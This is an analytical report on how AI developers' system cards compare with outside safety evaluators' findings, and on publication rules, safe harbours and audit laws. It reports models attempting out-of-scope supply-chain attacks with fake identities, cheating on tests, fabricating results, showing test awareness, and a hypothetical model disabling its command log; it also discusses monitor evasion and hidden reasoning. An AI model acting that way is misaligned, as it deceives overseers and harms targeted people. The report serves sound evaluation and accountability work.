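| OpenAI's cyber classifiers | Not mentioned in the summary | AISI tested with them off |
| Main caveat | Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation | The same |

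The two accounts agree on the main finding. OpenAI's summary includes the malicious code, the fake identities and Astra's attempts to win developers' trust with legitimate contributions. The card also clearly explains the main caveat, which is that the test is much weaker evidence about Astra's real-world behaviour if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake. But models from other developers had attacked real targets after wrongly describing them as simulated, so Astra's suspicion that its targets were fake is only partly reassuring.

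The attack rates, 12% in the card and 29.2% in AISI's later report, are harder to reconcile. With 499 runs, chance would usually move a rate of 12% only about three percentage points up or down. The higher figure therefore probably comes from a different set of runs, a changed simulation or a different way of counting. New runs are plausible because AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when the card appeared. Someone who read only the card would have thought the attacks less than half as common as AISI later reported, but that does not mean OpenAI misreported the number it had in September.

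In the overview of its system card, OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope", but in AISI's test, Astra completed an out-of-scope attack more than four times as often as Sol.

Both statements can be true because they rest on different tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Most of those tasks presumably gave a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI chose a situation in which cheating was tempting. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket also accepts that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but not that this shows it will respect limits everywhere.

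The card reported AISI's finding but left out the number that would have shown Astra doing worse than its predecessor. OpenAI's launch post went further, calling Astra the best-aligned model in the world. Someone who saw only that claim would have had no reason to expect AISI's result.

The other differences do not all favour OpenAI. AISI observed that Astra asked for permission, which the earlier models never did, and this reflects well on Astra. OpenAI would also have benefited from telling readers that AISI had switched off the classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity.

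### Findings that only the system card reports

In the card, OpenAI also published AISI's results on *monitorability* (how easily a monitor could catch the model misbehaving). AISI's blog listed no separate post on them up to late October, so the card is apparently the only public account.

AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with both abilities could do more of its reasoning without writing it down and change the wording of the reasoning that monitors can read. AISI also found that summaries of the model's reasoning were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks.

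OpenAI kept AISI's caveats in its summary. AISI had little time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent. It warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute result. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it made "no claims about the overall monitorability of the model".

Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra, with access to its chain of thought for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

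This summary keeps a damaging caveat but is still incomplete. Apollo used six test environments, but OpenAI's system card gives a rate of misbehaviour for only one task. OpenAI also reports that Astra sometimes repeated its false claims when questioned afterwards, but not how often. Only Apollo could fill those gaps, by publishing a fuller account.

Apollo also made the best-known adverse finding in a system card. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo had tested an early snapshot, found high rates of scheming and deception, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version, so Apollo's advice was not about the released model, but readers of the card had to rely on Anthropic's claim that further training had largely fixed the problem.

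A system card may name an outside evaluator even when the developer ran the test itself. OpenAI tested Astra on 322 virology questions from SecureBio and reported a score of 55.78%, against an average of 22.1% for human experts. SecureBio supplied the questions and its preferred scoring rules, but OpenAI ran the test and scored the answers.

### METR on GPT‑5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol

According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT‑5.6 Sol system card "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR's own report also describes how the model cheated. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

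METR also showed how cheating affected the measurement. Besides the estimates of 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, it calculated a time horizon of 71 hours by discarding the runs in which it had detected cheating. The 95% confidence interval for that third estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate is almost useless for judging how capable the model is.

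If a developer quoted only the 11.3 hours, it would accurately report the result of METR's standard method. But readers would not know that METR considered none of its estimates robust, and they would take the number for a reliable measurement. A short summary could leave out the examples of cheating without misleading readers in this way.

A summary can also easily leave out METR's interpretation of the cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

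That warning is relevant to Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later. OpenAI reported about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol and presented the drop as an improvement in alignment. In the same card, it reported that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and at evading monitors when told to. Astra may be better behaved, and OpenAI notes that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. But someone who had read METR's report on Sol would treat the drop in flags more cautiously than someone who had read only OpenAI's cards.

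METR opens its GPT‑5 report by referring to the description of its work in OpenAI's system card, an assessment of whether the model could pose catastrophic risks through three kinds of threat. This suggests that METR accepted OpenAI's account of what it had been asked to study. It is weak evidence that the two agreed more widely, because OpenAI had to approve METR's text and could have objected to a sentence that contradicted the card.

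How much a system card contains also depends on the developer. Mowshowitz, reviewing the GPT‑5.6 card on thezvi, called it "a light read" and wrote that OpenAI's cards lack many things found in Anthropic's. When a short OpenAI card omits an evaluator's finding, the omission may therefore reflect OpenAI's general habits more than its opinion of the evaluator.

### The same conclusion for different reasons

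An evaluator can agree with a developer's conclusion about a model's risk but find the support for it inadequate. METR accepted Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

The two verdicts matched, and that may have been enough for deciding whether to use the model at the time. The disagreement over the argument matters more for deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next report, because an argument that fails for a weak model will also fail for a stronger one. METR later criticized the August report's facts as well as its argument.

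SecureBio has reviewed Anthropic's case on biological risks in a similar way. Under SecureBio's published rules, its own reports can add to a developer's text because it discloses which versions of a model it could use, any access limits that prevented an adequate assessment, and whether it received funding. OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work on Astra gives the length and type of access but does not mention whether OpenAI paid for the work.

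Anthropic does not always publish an outside assessment alongside its own. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes the company for disclosing no independent evaluation of the model's chemical and biological risks, although the company's own case relied largely on subjective evidence. The reviewers wanted an outsider to see all the non-public data and get answers to follow-up questions, and pointed to SecureBio's earlier review as a description of how this could work. Without such a review, readers have nothing to compare Anthropic's text with.

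### Different versions and different numbers

Some apparent disagreements arise because the two sides are describing different versions of a model. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

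OpenAI's answer is consistent with AISI's result because AISI measured what the model could do, while OpenAI described what a customer could get it to do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats in AISI's own report, including that the safeguards were off and that no human defenders were watching the network. The AISI result remains relevant to the product because the released model might still help an attacker who got past the safeguards.

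Press accounts of this test also differ. TRT Haber reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of about $50, while Help Net Security reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The shorter time is presumably from one of the fastest runs, in which case both accounts are correct.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in cyber capability but essentially no change in Astra's ability to evade detection. On one set of long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. A one-line summary that mentioned only the sharp increase would be fair to Irregular's main result, but it would omit the finding most useful to a company worried about whether its security staff would notice an attack.

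### What a comparison can show when the drafts are private

OpenAI's account of AISI's test may lack the Sol figure for several reasons. AISI may have tested Sol only after the card came out. OpenAI may have received the figure in time and left it out. Or AISI may have asked to keep the comparison for its own post. The published texts are consistent with all three explanations, so they show that the card lacked an important comparison but not that OpenAI suppressed it.

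OpenAI's other choices in the system card make deliberate suppression somewhat less likely. It published comparisons with Sol that made Astra look worse, such as those on hidden reasoning and control over its chain of thought, as well as Apollo's view that the favourable results proved little. A company trying to remove every bad comparison would probably have removed these first. But OpenAI could still have treated one result differently because that result undercut the claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope.

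Evaluators could settle much of this by publishing a few details about timing, which would not reveal how the model works. If AISI stated when it ran each test, when it sent the results to OpenAI and whether it saw the summary before release, readers would know which omissions OpenAI could have avoided.

If the developer had to approve the evaluator's report, a mild report does not independently confirm the developer's mild summary. The evaluator may simply have found little to worry about, but the developer wrote one text and approved the other. An adverse finding that appears in both is more convincing, because the developer had a reason to leave it out.

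Omissions from a summary are also harder to notice than redactions. Anthropic lists one appendix in a risk report only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers at least know that something is missing. A system card that reports one of six test environments in detail has no similar marker for the details left out about the other five.

### Evaluators and developers without names

Readers can't compare an evaluator's account with the developer's when the developer doesn't name the evaluator. In its launch post for GPT‑5.6, OpenAI credits "expert organizations" and "trusted partners" with helping to test the safeguards before the wider release. Readers can't look up their reports, judge their expertise or ask them whether they agree with OpenAI's description of the work. Some may be organisations that OpenAI names elsewhere, but it doesn't identify them in the post.

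Zhipu AI's answers to the 2025 survey are even harder to use. The company ticked the box saying that it had commissioned outside tests before release, but explained that it "intend[s] to share" its model with independent organisations, which sounds like a plan. It also reported giving evaluators more than three weeks of access, with no limits on how often they could query the model. On paper, this was more generous than OpenAI, which reported longer than two weeks and some limits.

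Zhipu also claimed four different publication arrangements. It said that evaluators could publish without approval after release, that they could publish after company review, that it had committed to reprinting an independent report without redactions, and that it published reports, possibly with redactions. All four could be true if evaluators had different terms, but Zhipu didn't explain which terms applied to whom. It also kept the evaluators' names secret, so outsiders can't find the unredacted report it promised to reprint or establish whether it exists.

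xAI's answer, that it had commissioned no such tests, was less impressive but clearer.

Developers sometimes leave out the name of a rival that the evaluator identifies. On 4 August 2026, AISI and OpenAI both described an incident in which AI agents took action against real people and organisations during AISI's security tests. OpenAI wrote that two of the 19 events involved its own GPT‑5.6 Sol and attributed the rest to "models from another lab". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI named the other model as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and counted 17 actions by it.

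The counts in the two accounts match. OpenAI's readers learned what its own model had done, and that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers, which both help to explain how the incident could happen. But an Anthropic customer who read only OpenAI's account would not have known that the incident involved the model they were using. AISI also cautioned that the 19 actions came from "a few connected behaviors" and were not 19 separate cases. The total is easy to misread as a score because OpenAI's share was two.

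## Contracted testing before release compared with independent research on released models

Once a developer has released a model, anyone with an account can test it. A researcher who does this without an evaluation contract has not promised to keep her results secret, and the developer has no right to read her paper before she publishes it. But the terms of service she accepted when she opened the account limit which tests she may run.

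### Terms of service and account bans

*Terms of service* are the rules that every user of a product accepts, including a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what safety testers do. For example, testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon means asking it for something the usage policy forbids.

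The rules had not become much more favorable to researchers by November 2025, when Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI for *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*. All five companies banned some form of platform abuse, which often included getting around a model's safeguards. Some bans also affect whole fields of research. OpenAI required its "review and approval" for national security uses but provided no link for requesting it. Anthropic banned systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies also change their terms at irregular intervals, so a long project can break rules that didn't exist when it started.

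Anthropic's latest usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It also applies to people who use Claude through a cloud provider or another company's product, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). One new rule forbids sustained, needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* quotes the company as saying that this rule does not apply to "model testing and research". This exception covers researchers who insult Claude for an experiment, but it is not a general exemption for researchers who try to break its safeguards.

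The usual penalty is losing the account, which can also stop a researcher's other projects that use the same model. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies had good reasons. In the case they do describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator could plagiarise existing work, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. A suspended researcher can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and a blocked credit card or email address makes it hard to open a new account.

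Developers can also suspend researchers by mistake. In October 2026 a security researcher known as log4j, who had been studying what data a Samsung television collected, reported that OpenAI had closed his account for "Cyber Abuse". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports his claim that the ban followed his use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to take apart the television's software. According to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, he denied using OpenAI's products to find or exploit security holes, and OpenAI had not confirmed the cause of the ban by 28 October. An OpenAI engineer called such blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing the problem. Although the researcher was not testing a model, the same filters could be even more likely to flag someone checking whether Codex would write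 malicious code.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

In the United States, a developer could also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is uncertain how far either law covers someone who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues note that the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on AI models.

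Some violations of both laws are crimes. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. The policy does not prevent companies from suing. It covers work on security flaws, so a study of racial bias or harmful medical advice may fall outside it. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should explicitly protect research on such problems too.

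There is less evidence that developers will sue AI testers than that they will suspend their accounts. The lawsuits and legal threats that the safe-harbour researchers cite come mostly from traditional security research. In their closest AI example, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times and alleged that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat an academic who reported a safety flaw. Still, a graduate student without a lawyer may avoid a test even if the risk of a lawsuit is small.

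### How much research the rules deter

Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from informal discussions that Longpre and colleagues had with other researchers who test AI systems. They describe researchers who waited for someone else to publish a certain kind of attack before trying it themselves, or who shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had an incentive to study milder problems, such as offensive text instead of more disturbing images.

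The study argues for a remedy and gives no count of abandoned projects. It acknowledges that its sample is skewed because it includes only people who chose to do safety research. It leaves out those who gave up entirely, so it could understate the problem. But it also found that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly, and it cites dozens of published studies that exposed flaws in commercial models. The rules seem to have delayed or narrowed research more than they stopped it. Geiger told the October 2024 workshop that real examples of deterred research would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection, which suggests that well-documented cases were still scarce.

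### What a safe harbour would promise

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to penalise researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues ask developers for a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue these researchers, and a technical one, which is a promise not to ban them.

Under the legal promise, the developer would take no legal action against a researcher who followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no copyright claim over bypassed safeguards, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith. The promise could not protect her from criminal law, which matters for tests that might produce illegal images.

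Under the technical promise, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and would reinstate any accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would offer a transparent appeals process and an access programme with independent review of applications. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might harm its interests.

In return, researchers would avoid harming users or looking at other people's data, and would promptly report any vulnerabilities they found. They would keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so the developer could fix the problem first. A safe harbour can therefore delay publication even by a researcher who has signed no NDA, but the delay ends on a known date, whether or not the developer agrees to publication.

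The 90-day custom comes from software security. It works better for a jailbreak that the developer can block than for a model's general tendency to lie about its work. Disclosing such a tendency gives attackers little help, and the developer may be unable to remove it in 90 days. At the same workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described his practice for disclosing AI flaws as ad hoc. He pointed out that it is unclear whom to tell when other companies have built the flawed model into their products.

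The proposal depends heavily on who judges good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher qualified. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential to remove this discretion, because a researcher who embarrassed the company would have to depend on the company's goodwill for protection.

Developers have trouble telling researchers from attackers. Anthropic closed several accounts that scientists had used for work on dangerous diseases, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model*. It had found no concrete case of harmful intent and accepted that the work might have been beneficial. But it suspected the researchers of hiding their location or identity, having links to a government or military in a banned country, or both, so it chose caution.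 A rule that protected anyone claiming to do research would have protected these accounts.

The 2024 proposal would let researchers register their names, institutions and plans in advance. If a filter flagged an account, the developer would check it against the registration before suspending it, and the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within about 30 days. But a developer that knows which account belongs to a tester could treat it differently from an ordinary customer's. The proposal's other option reduces that risk by having universities or nonprofits approve researchers, give them access through the institution's own account and answer for any misuse.

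### Which developers have adopted such terms

As of late 2026, no major developer is known to have adopted both promises in full. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that none of the seven companies in the original study offered comprehensive protection, though more than 350 people had signed an open letter asking for it. They recommended that governments require safe harbours if companies would not offer them.

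Three companies had taken partial steps toward protecting independent research. After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic safety research. Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests if researchers disclosed the results properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic began paying for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as biological weapons, but this does not protect other kinds of testing.

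These exceptions complicate Davidson and colleagues' conclusion that research on breaking safeguards "would be prohibited". Companies often put their promises to researchers in a separate disclosure or bug-bounty policy, so a comparison of general terms can miss them. Separate policies also leave researchers to work out which document takes precedence. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would settle this by explicitly permitting research with ethical oversight.

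In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, offered its customers a ready-made *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it commits to take no legal action over good-faith AI research, to make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and to speak up for a researcher whom someone else sues. These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The statement makes no express promise about account suspensions and names no independent judge of good faith. It also covers only research that the tester reports to the company, so someone who published without reporting could lose the protection.

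Adoption of HackerOne's safe harbor for AI testing is optional, and Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) names no AI developer that had signed up at the launch. The safe harbor also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A company whose chatbot runs on an OpenAI model could use it to authorise tests of the chatbot, but not of the model.

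### Access programmes and tests without company involvement

Some researchers get special access without becoming formal evaluators. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models, with applications closing on 10 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, researchers could build new tests or demonstrate how a model without further safeguards might cause serious harm. OpenAI stressed that the programme did not replace its formal safety testing.

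The announcement does not say whether participants could publish. Since OpenAI requires approval to publish results from pre-release testing, they probably had no more freedom to publish than a contracted evaluator.

Programmes for released models can offer deeper access or free credits, but the developer usually chooses who gets in. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps, and companies often do not notify applicants they reject. A developer can therefore influence the published results by admitting researchers whose interests suit it, even if it never reads a draft.

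METR has also tested models without their developers' involvement. In METR's list of evaluations, the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are dated February and March 2025, between six and seven weeks after each model's release. METR's partnership reports on GPT‑5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are dated the day each model launched. In these cases, at least, readers had a report sooner when METR had worked under an agreement.

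METR's independent work depended heavily on the developers' decision to make the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloadable. METR could therefore test them on its own computers, where no developer could suspend METR's account or change the model halfway through. A downloaded model still comes with a licence, but the developer has much less practical control over it. METR's list includes no comparable report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

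### Access and influence on each route

| | Contracted testing before release | Independent research after release |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Often days or weeks before release | Release day at the earliest |
| Access | Can include early versions, weaker safeguards and the model's written reasoning | The same product that customers use, or the weights if anyone can download them |
| Freedom to publish | Depends on the contract; the developer may have a veto | No approval needed, though disclosure rules may delay details |
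| Legal risk | Breach of contract if the evaluator reveals secrets; the developer has authorised the tests | Account suspension, and possibly a lawsuit over the tests themselves |
| Influence on release | Can lead the developer to fix or delay the model | Cannot affect the first release, but can prompt a later fix and warn users |

The difference in access affects what a finding means. An independent researcher tests the product people use, but when a chatbot refuses a request, the researcher often cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter stopped it. A contracted evaluator can ask the developer to switch off the filter, as AISI did when it tested GPT‑6 Astra.

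### A July finding in a September model

On 14 July 2026 an evaluator finds that an unreleased coding model sometimes turns off the log of its own commands when a task goes badly. The developer plans to release the model on 15 September.

If the evaluator works under a contract, it can tell the developer about the problem at once, which leaves nine weeks to retrain the model or postpone the release. The public may hear about it on 15 September, from the system card or from a report that the developer has approved. If the developer refuses consent, the public may never hear about it. Even with the two-year limit in OpenAI's researcher wording, the evaluator might have to stay silent until about July 2028.

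If the contract lets the developer redact the finding but not veto it, the evaluator could publish in August, before the public has used the model. The evaluator would need permission to discuss unreleased models, which even evaluators with editorial control, such as Transluce, do not always have.

A researcher with no contract cannot begin until 15 September. The evaluator cannot tell her about the behaviour, so she has to discover it herself. If she notices it on 29 September, she can post her evidence that day. If she reports it to the developer under a 90-day rule, she can publish the details on 28 December. Without that delay, a fuller study that took as long as METR's work on the DeepSeek models would appear around the end of October. She still could not tell readers that the developer had known about the behaviour since July.

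She might also find nothing, because the developer had trained the behaviour out of the model in August. Customers would be safer, but other laboratories would not learn that their own models might develop the same behaviour if trained similarly. If the developer did not disclose the original problem, the evaluator would need its permission to warn those laboratories.

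## Publication by government institutes and legally required auditors

Government institutes do not rely on developers for income, and legally required audits do not depend on a developer's invitation, which should make it easier to publish unfavorable findings. However, the UK and US institutes have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and the first US state law to require audits of frontier developers leaves it to the developer to publish the auditor's report.

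### The UK and US institutes

The UK's AISI belongs to a government department, and the US CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Neither institute is known to have published the full text of its agreements with developers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may block a report or only comment on it.

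The agreements clearly allow some publication. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But a developer's document can be the only public record even of a government test, as it apparently is for some of AISI's results on GPT‑6 Astra.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote before it took its present name in February 2025, explains how the institute protects developers' secrets. Each testing group has a named list of members, who see only the information they need. AISI uses one code name for the company and another for the test. It wants enough time to report its results to the developer before release, but the post does not say when, or whether, the public should get them.

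AISI also has its own information to protect. It wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, because a company that saw the questions could prepare its next model for them. At the time of the post, it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might affect national security. The government could therefore keep a finding about biological weapons secret even if the developer did not object to publication.

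Before AISI receives a model, it writes and approves a draft report that includes its methods and the kind of headline claims it expects to make, mainly to save time and improve quality. If AISI later published this draft beside the final report, readers could see whether a test or a planned comparison had been removed, which could help them judge the developer's influence. They still could not tell who had asked for the change, but they could ask AISI to explain it.

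### Freedom-of-information requests

Journalists can ask a public body for documents that a private evaluator could refuse to show them, but exemptions in both countries protect much of what the institutes hold.

Suppose a newspaper asks AISI for its correspondence with a developer and its test scores for an unreleased model. The UK's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else in confidence, which could cover technical documents the developer had sent. The scores fit that exemption less well because AISI's own staff produced them. AISI could instead argue that releasing the scores would harm the developer's commercial interests, but it would have to weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. It could also rely on an exemption for national security.

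The US federal exemption for confidential commercial information covers what the government obtained "from a person", so it may not cover a score that CAISI calculated itself. Before releasing information that a company has marked as confidential, a federal agency must generally notify the company and consider its objections. The agency makes the initial decision, which the company can challenge in court. The developer's right to object is weaker than the approval right in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts.

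### Who receives the full text under each law

Legislators in California, Illinois and the EU have written publication rules for developers or their auditors. The rules differ most in what the government receives.

| Rule | Who receives the fullest version | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | A summary, where it is needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk |
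| California SB 53 | The developer; the state receives summaries of risks from internal use | A safety framework and a transparency report for each new model |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, from its auditor | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit report |
| California SB 813 | Whoever the contract names | No required findings about any particular model |
| California AB 1405 | The audited company | Registration details about the auditor |

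### SB 53 and the duty to explain a redaction

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), the main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computation. With each new model, these developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which they can do in a system card.

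The last item covers the evaluators' involvement but not their opinions. If an evaluator's test formed part of the developer's own risk assessment, the summary of results should cover it. If the evaluator worked separately and concluded that the developer had underestimated a danger, the developer could apparently comply by stating only that the evaluator had tested the model for two weeks. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not safely imply that the evaluator had agreed. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

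A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the redacted information for five years.

On paper, SB 53 limits redactions more strictly than the agreement behind METR's November study, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Headcount figures, for example, may be non-public without being a trade secret. Under SB 53, the developer would have to show that removing them was necessary for one of the reasons listed in the law.

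The explanation resembles a redaction statement, but the developer writes it. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to explain how a redaction affects the conclusions, or to get an outside opinion such as the one METR gave on Anthropic's 2025 redactions. "We removed two paragraphs on training methods to protect trade secrets" could satisfy the law even if the whole safety argument depended on those paragraphs.

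The rule also covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with that part of the Act. It would apply if Anthropic removed an appendix from a required report. It did not oblige Anthropic to justify its redactions in the November study, because METR published that study and SB 53 did not require it.

California's government sees little more than the public does. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. California's public-records law does not apply to these summaries, so journalists have no right to see them, even if one reveals a developer's concern about an internal model.

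### Illinois's required audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies SB 53's redaction rule and adds a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to mandate such audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reporting. Its report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, recommend improvements, assess the company's internal controls, explain what kind of information the auditor reviewed, and list conflicts of interest. The Act does not require the auditor to test the models or decide whether they are safe, so a developer that followed a weak framework could receive a favourable report.

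Suppose an auditor reports on 1 June 2028 that a developer let employees use a new model for a month before completing a risk review that the company's framework required. By 1 July, the developer has to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It could probably redact what the employees used the model for if that revealed an unannounced product, but it would have to explain why. Redacting the finding about the late review would be much harder to justify, because a failure to follow a published procedure is not ordinarily a trade secret.

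Under the Act, the developer cannot withhold the whole report and must publish by a deadline. Both rules leave the public better off than OpenAI's approval clause does. The deadline applies even if the report would embarrass the company just before a launch or a sale of shares.

But the Act gives the auditor no right to publish the report or object to redactions. The developer may impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor, make it read documents on company premises and restrict note-taking. If the developer removed too much, the auditor might be the only outsider who knew, and its contract could forbid it to tell anyone. METR, by contrast, was free to tell readers in the November study.

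State officials would have trouble checking the redactions too. The developer sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency-management agency and the attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the Act grants it "with redactions". But another clause exempts "any unredacted version" in their possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to hold one sometimes. The Act does not specify how the state would get it. The attorney general could perhaps obtain the full text in a lawsuit against the developer, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

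The same clause protects the auditor's notes and working papers if the state receives them. As a result, no one could use a freedom-of-information request to get earlier drafts from the state and check whether the auditor had softened its conclusions after talking to the developer.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to failing to publish a compliant document and to making false statements about compliance with the company's own framework. A company would therefore risk a penalty if it published a summary claiming full compliance when the report described a serious deviation. No one else can sue under the Act, so an auditor or a member of the public who suspects an improper redaction depends on the attorney general to pursue it.

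### California's voluntary verifiers and registered auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws about the people who audit AI systems. Neither requires developers to publish an auditor's findings in the way SB 315 does.

SB 813 lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. Under the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit to develop or run an AI model in California.

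The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. It must consider whether an organisation can reach its conclusions free from the audited company's control, including through contractual safeguards where appropriate. The agency could use this to discourage contracts that let a developer change an auditor's conclusions. But an auditor that is free to reach its own conclusions may still need permission to publish them, and the law does not list publication rights among the criteria the agency must consider.

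A designated organisation reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding. An organisation designated in March 2028 would send its first report no earlier than March 2029. The report need not contain findings about a model. The auditor, rather than the developer, decides what to redact, on grounds similar to those in SB 53. It must explain its redactions in any published version.

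SB 813 also gives developers a reason to publicise an audit without publishing the results. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence, so having had an audit could help the developer in court. The other side would presumably want the auditor's findings, and the court might order the developer to produce the report, but the public might never see it.

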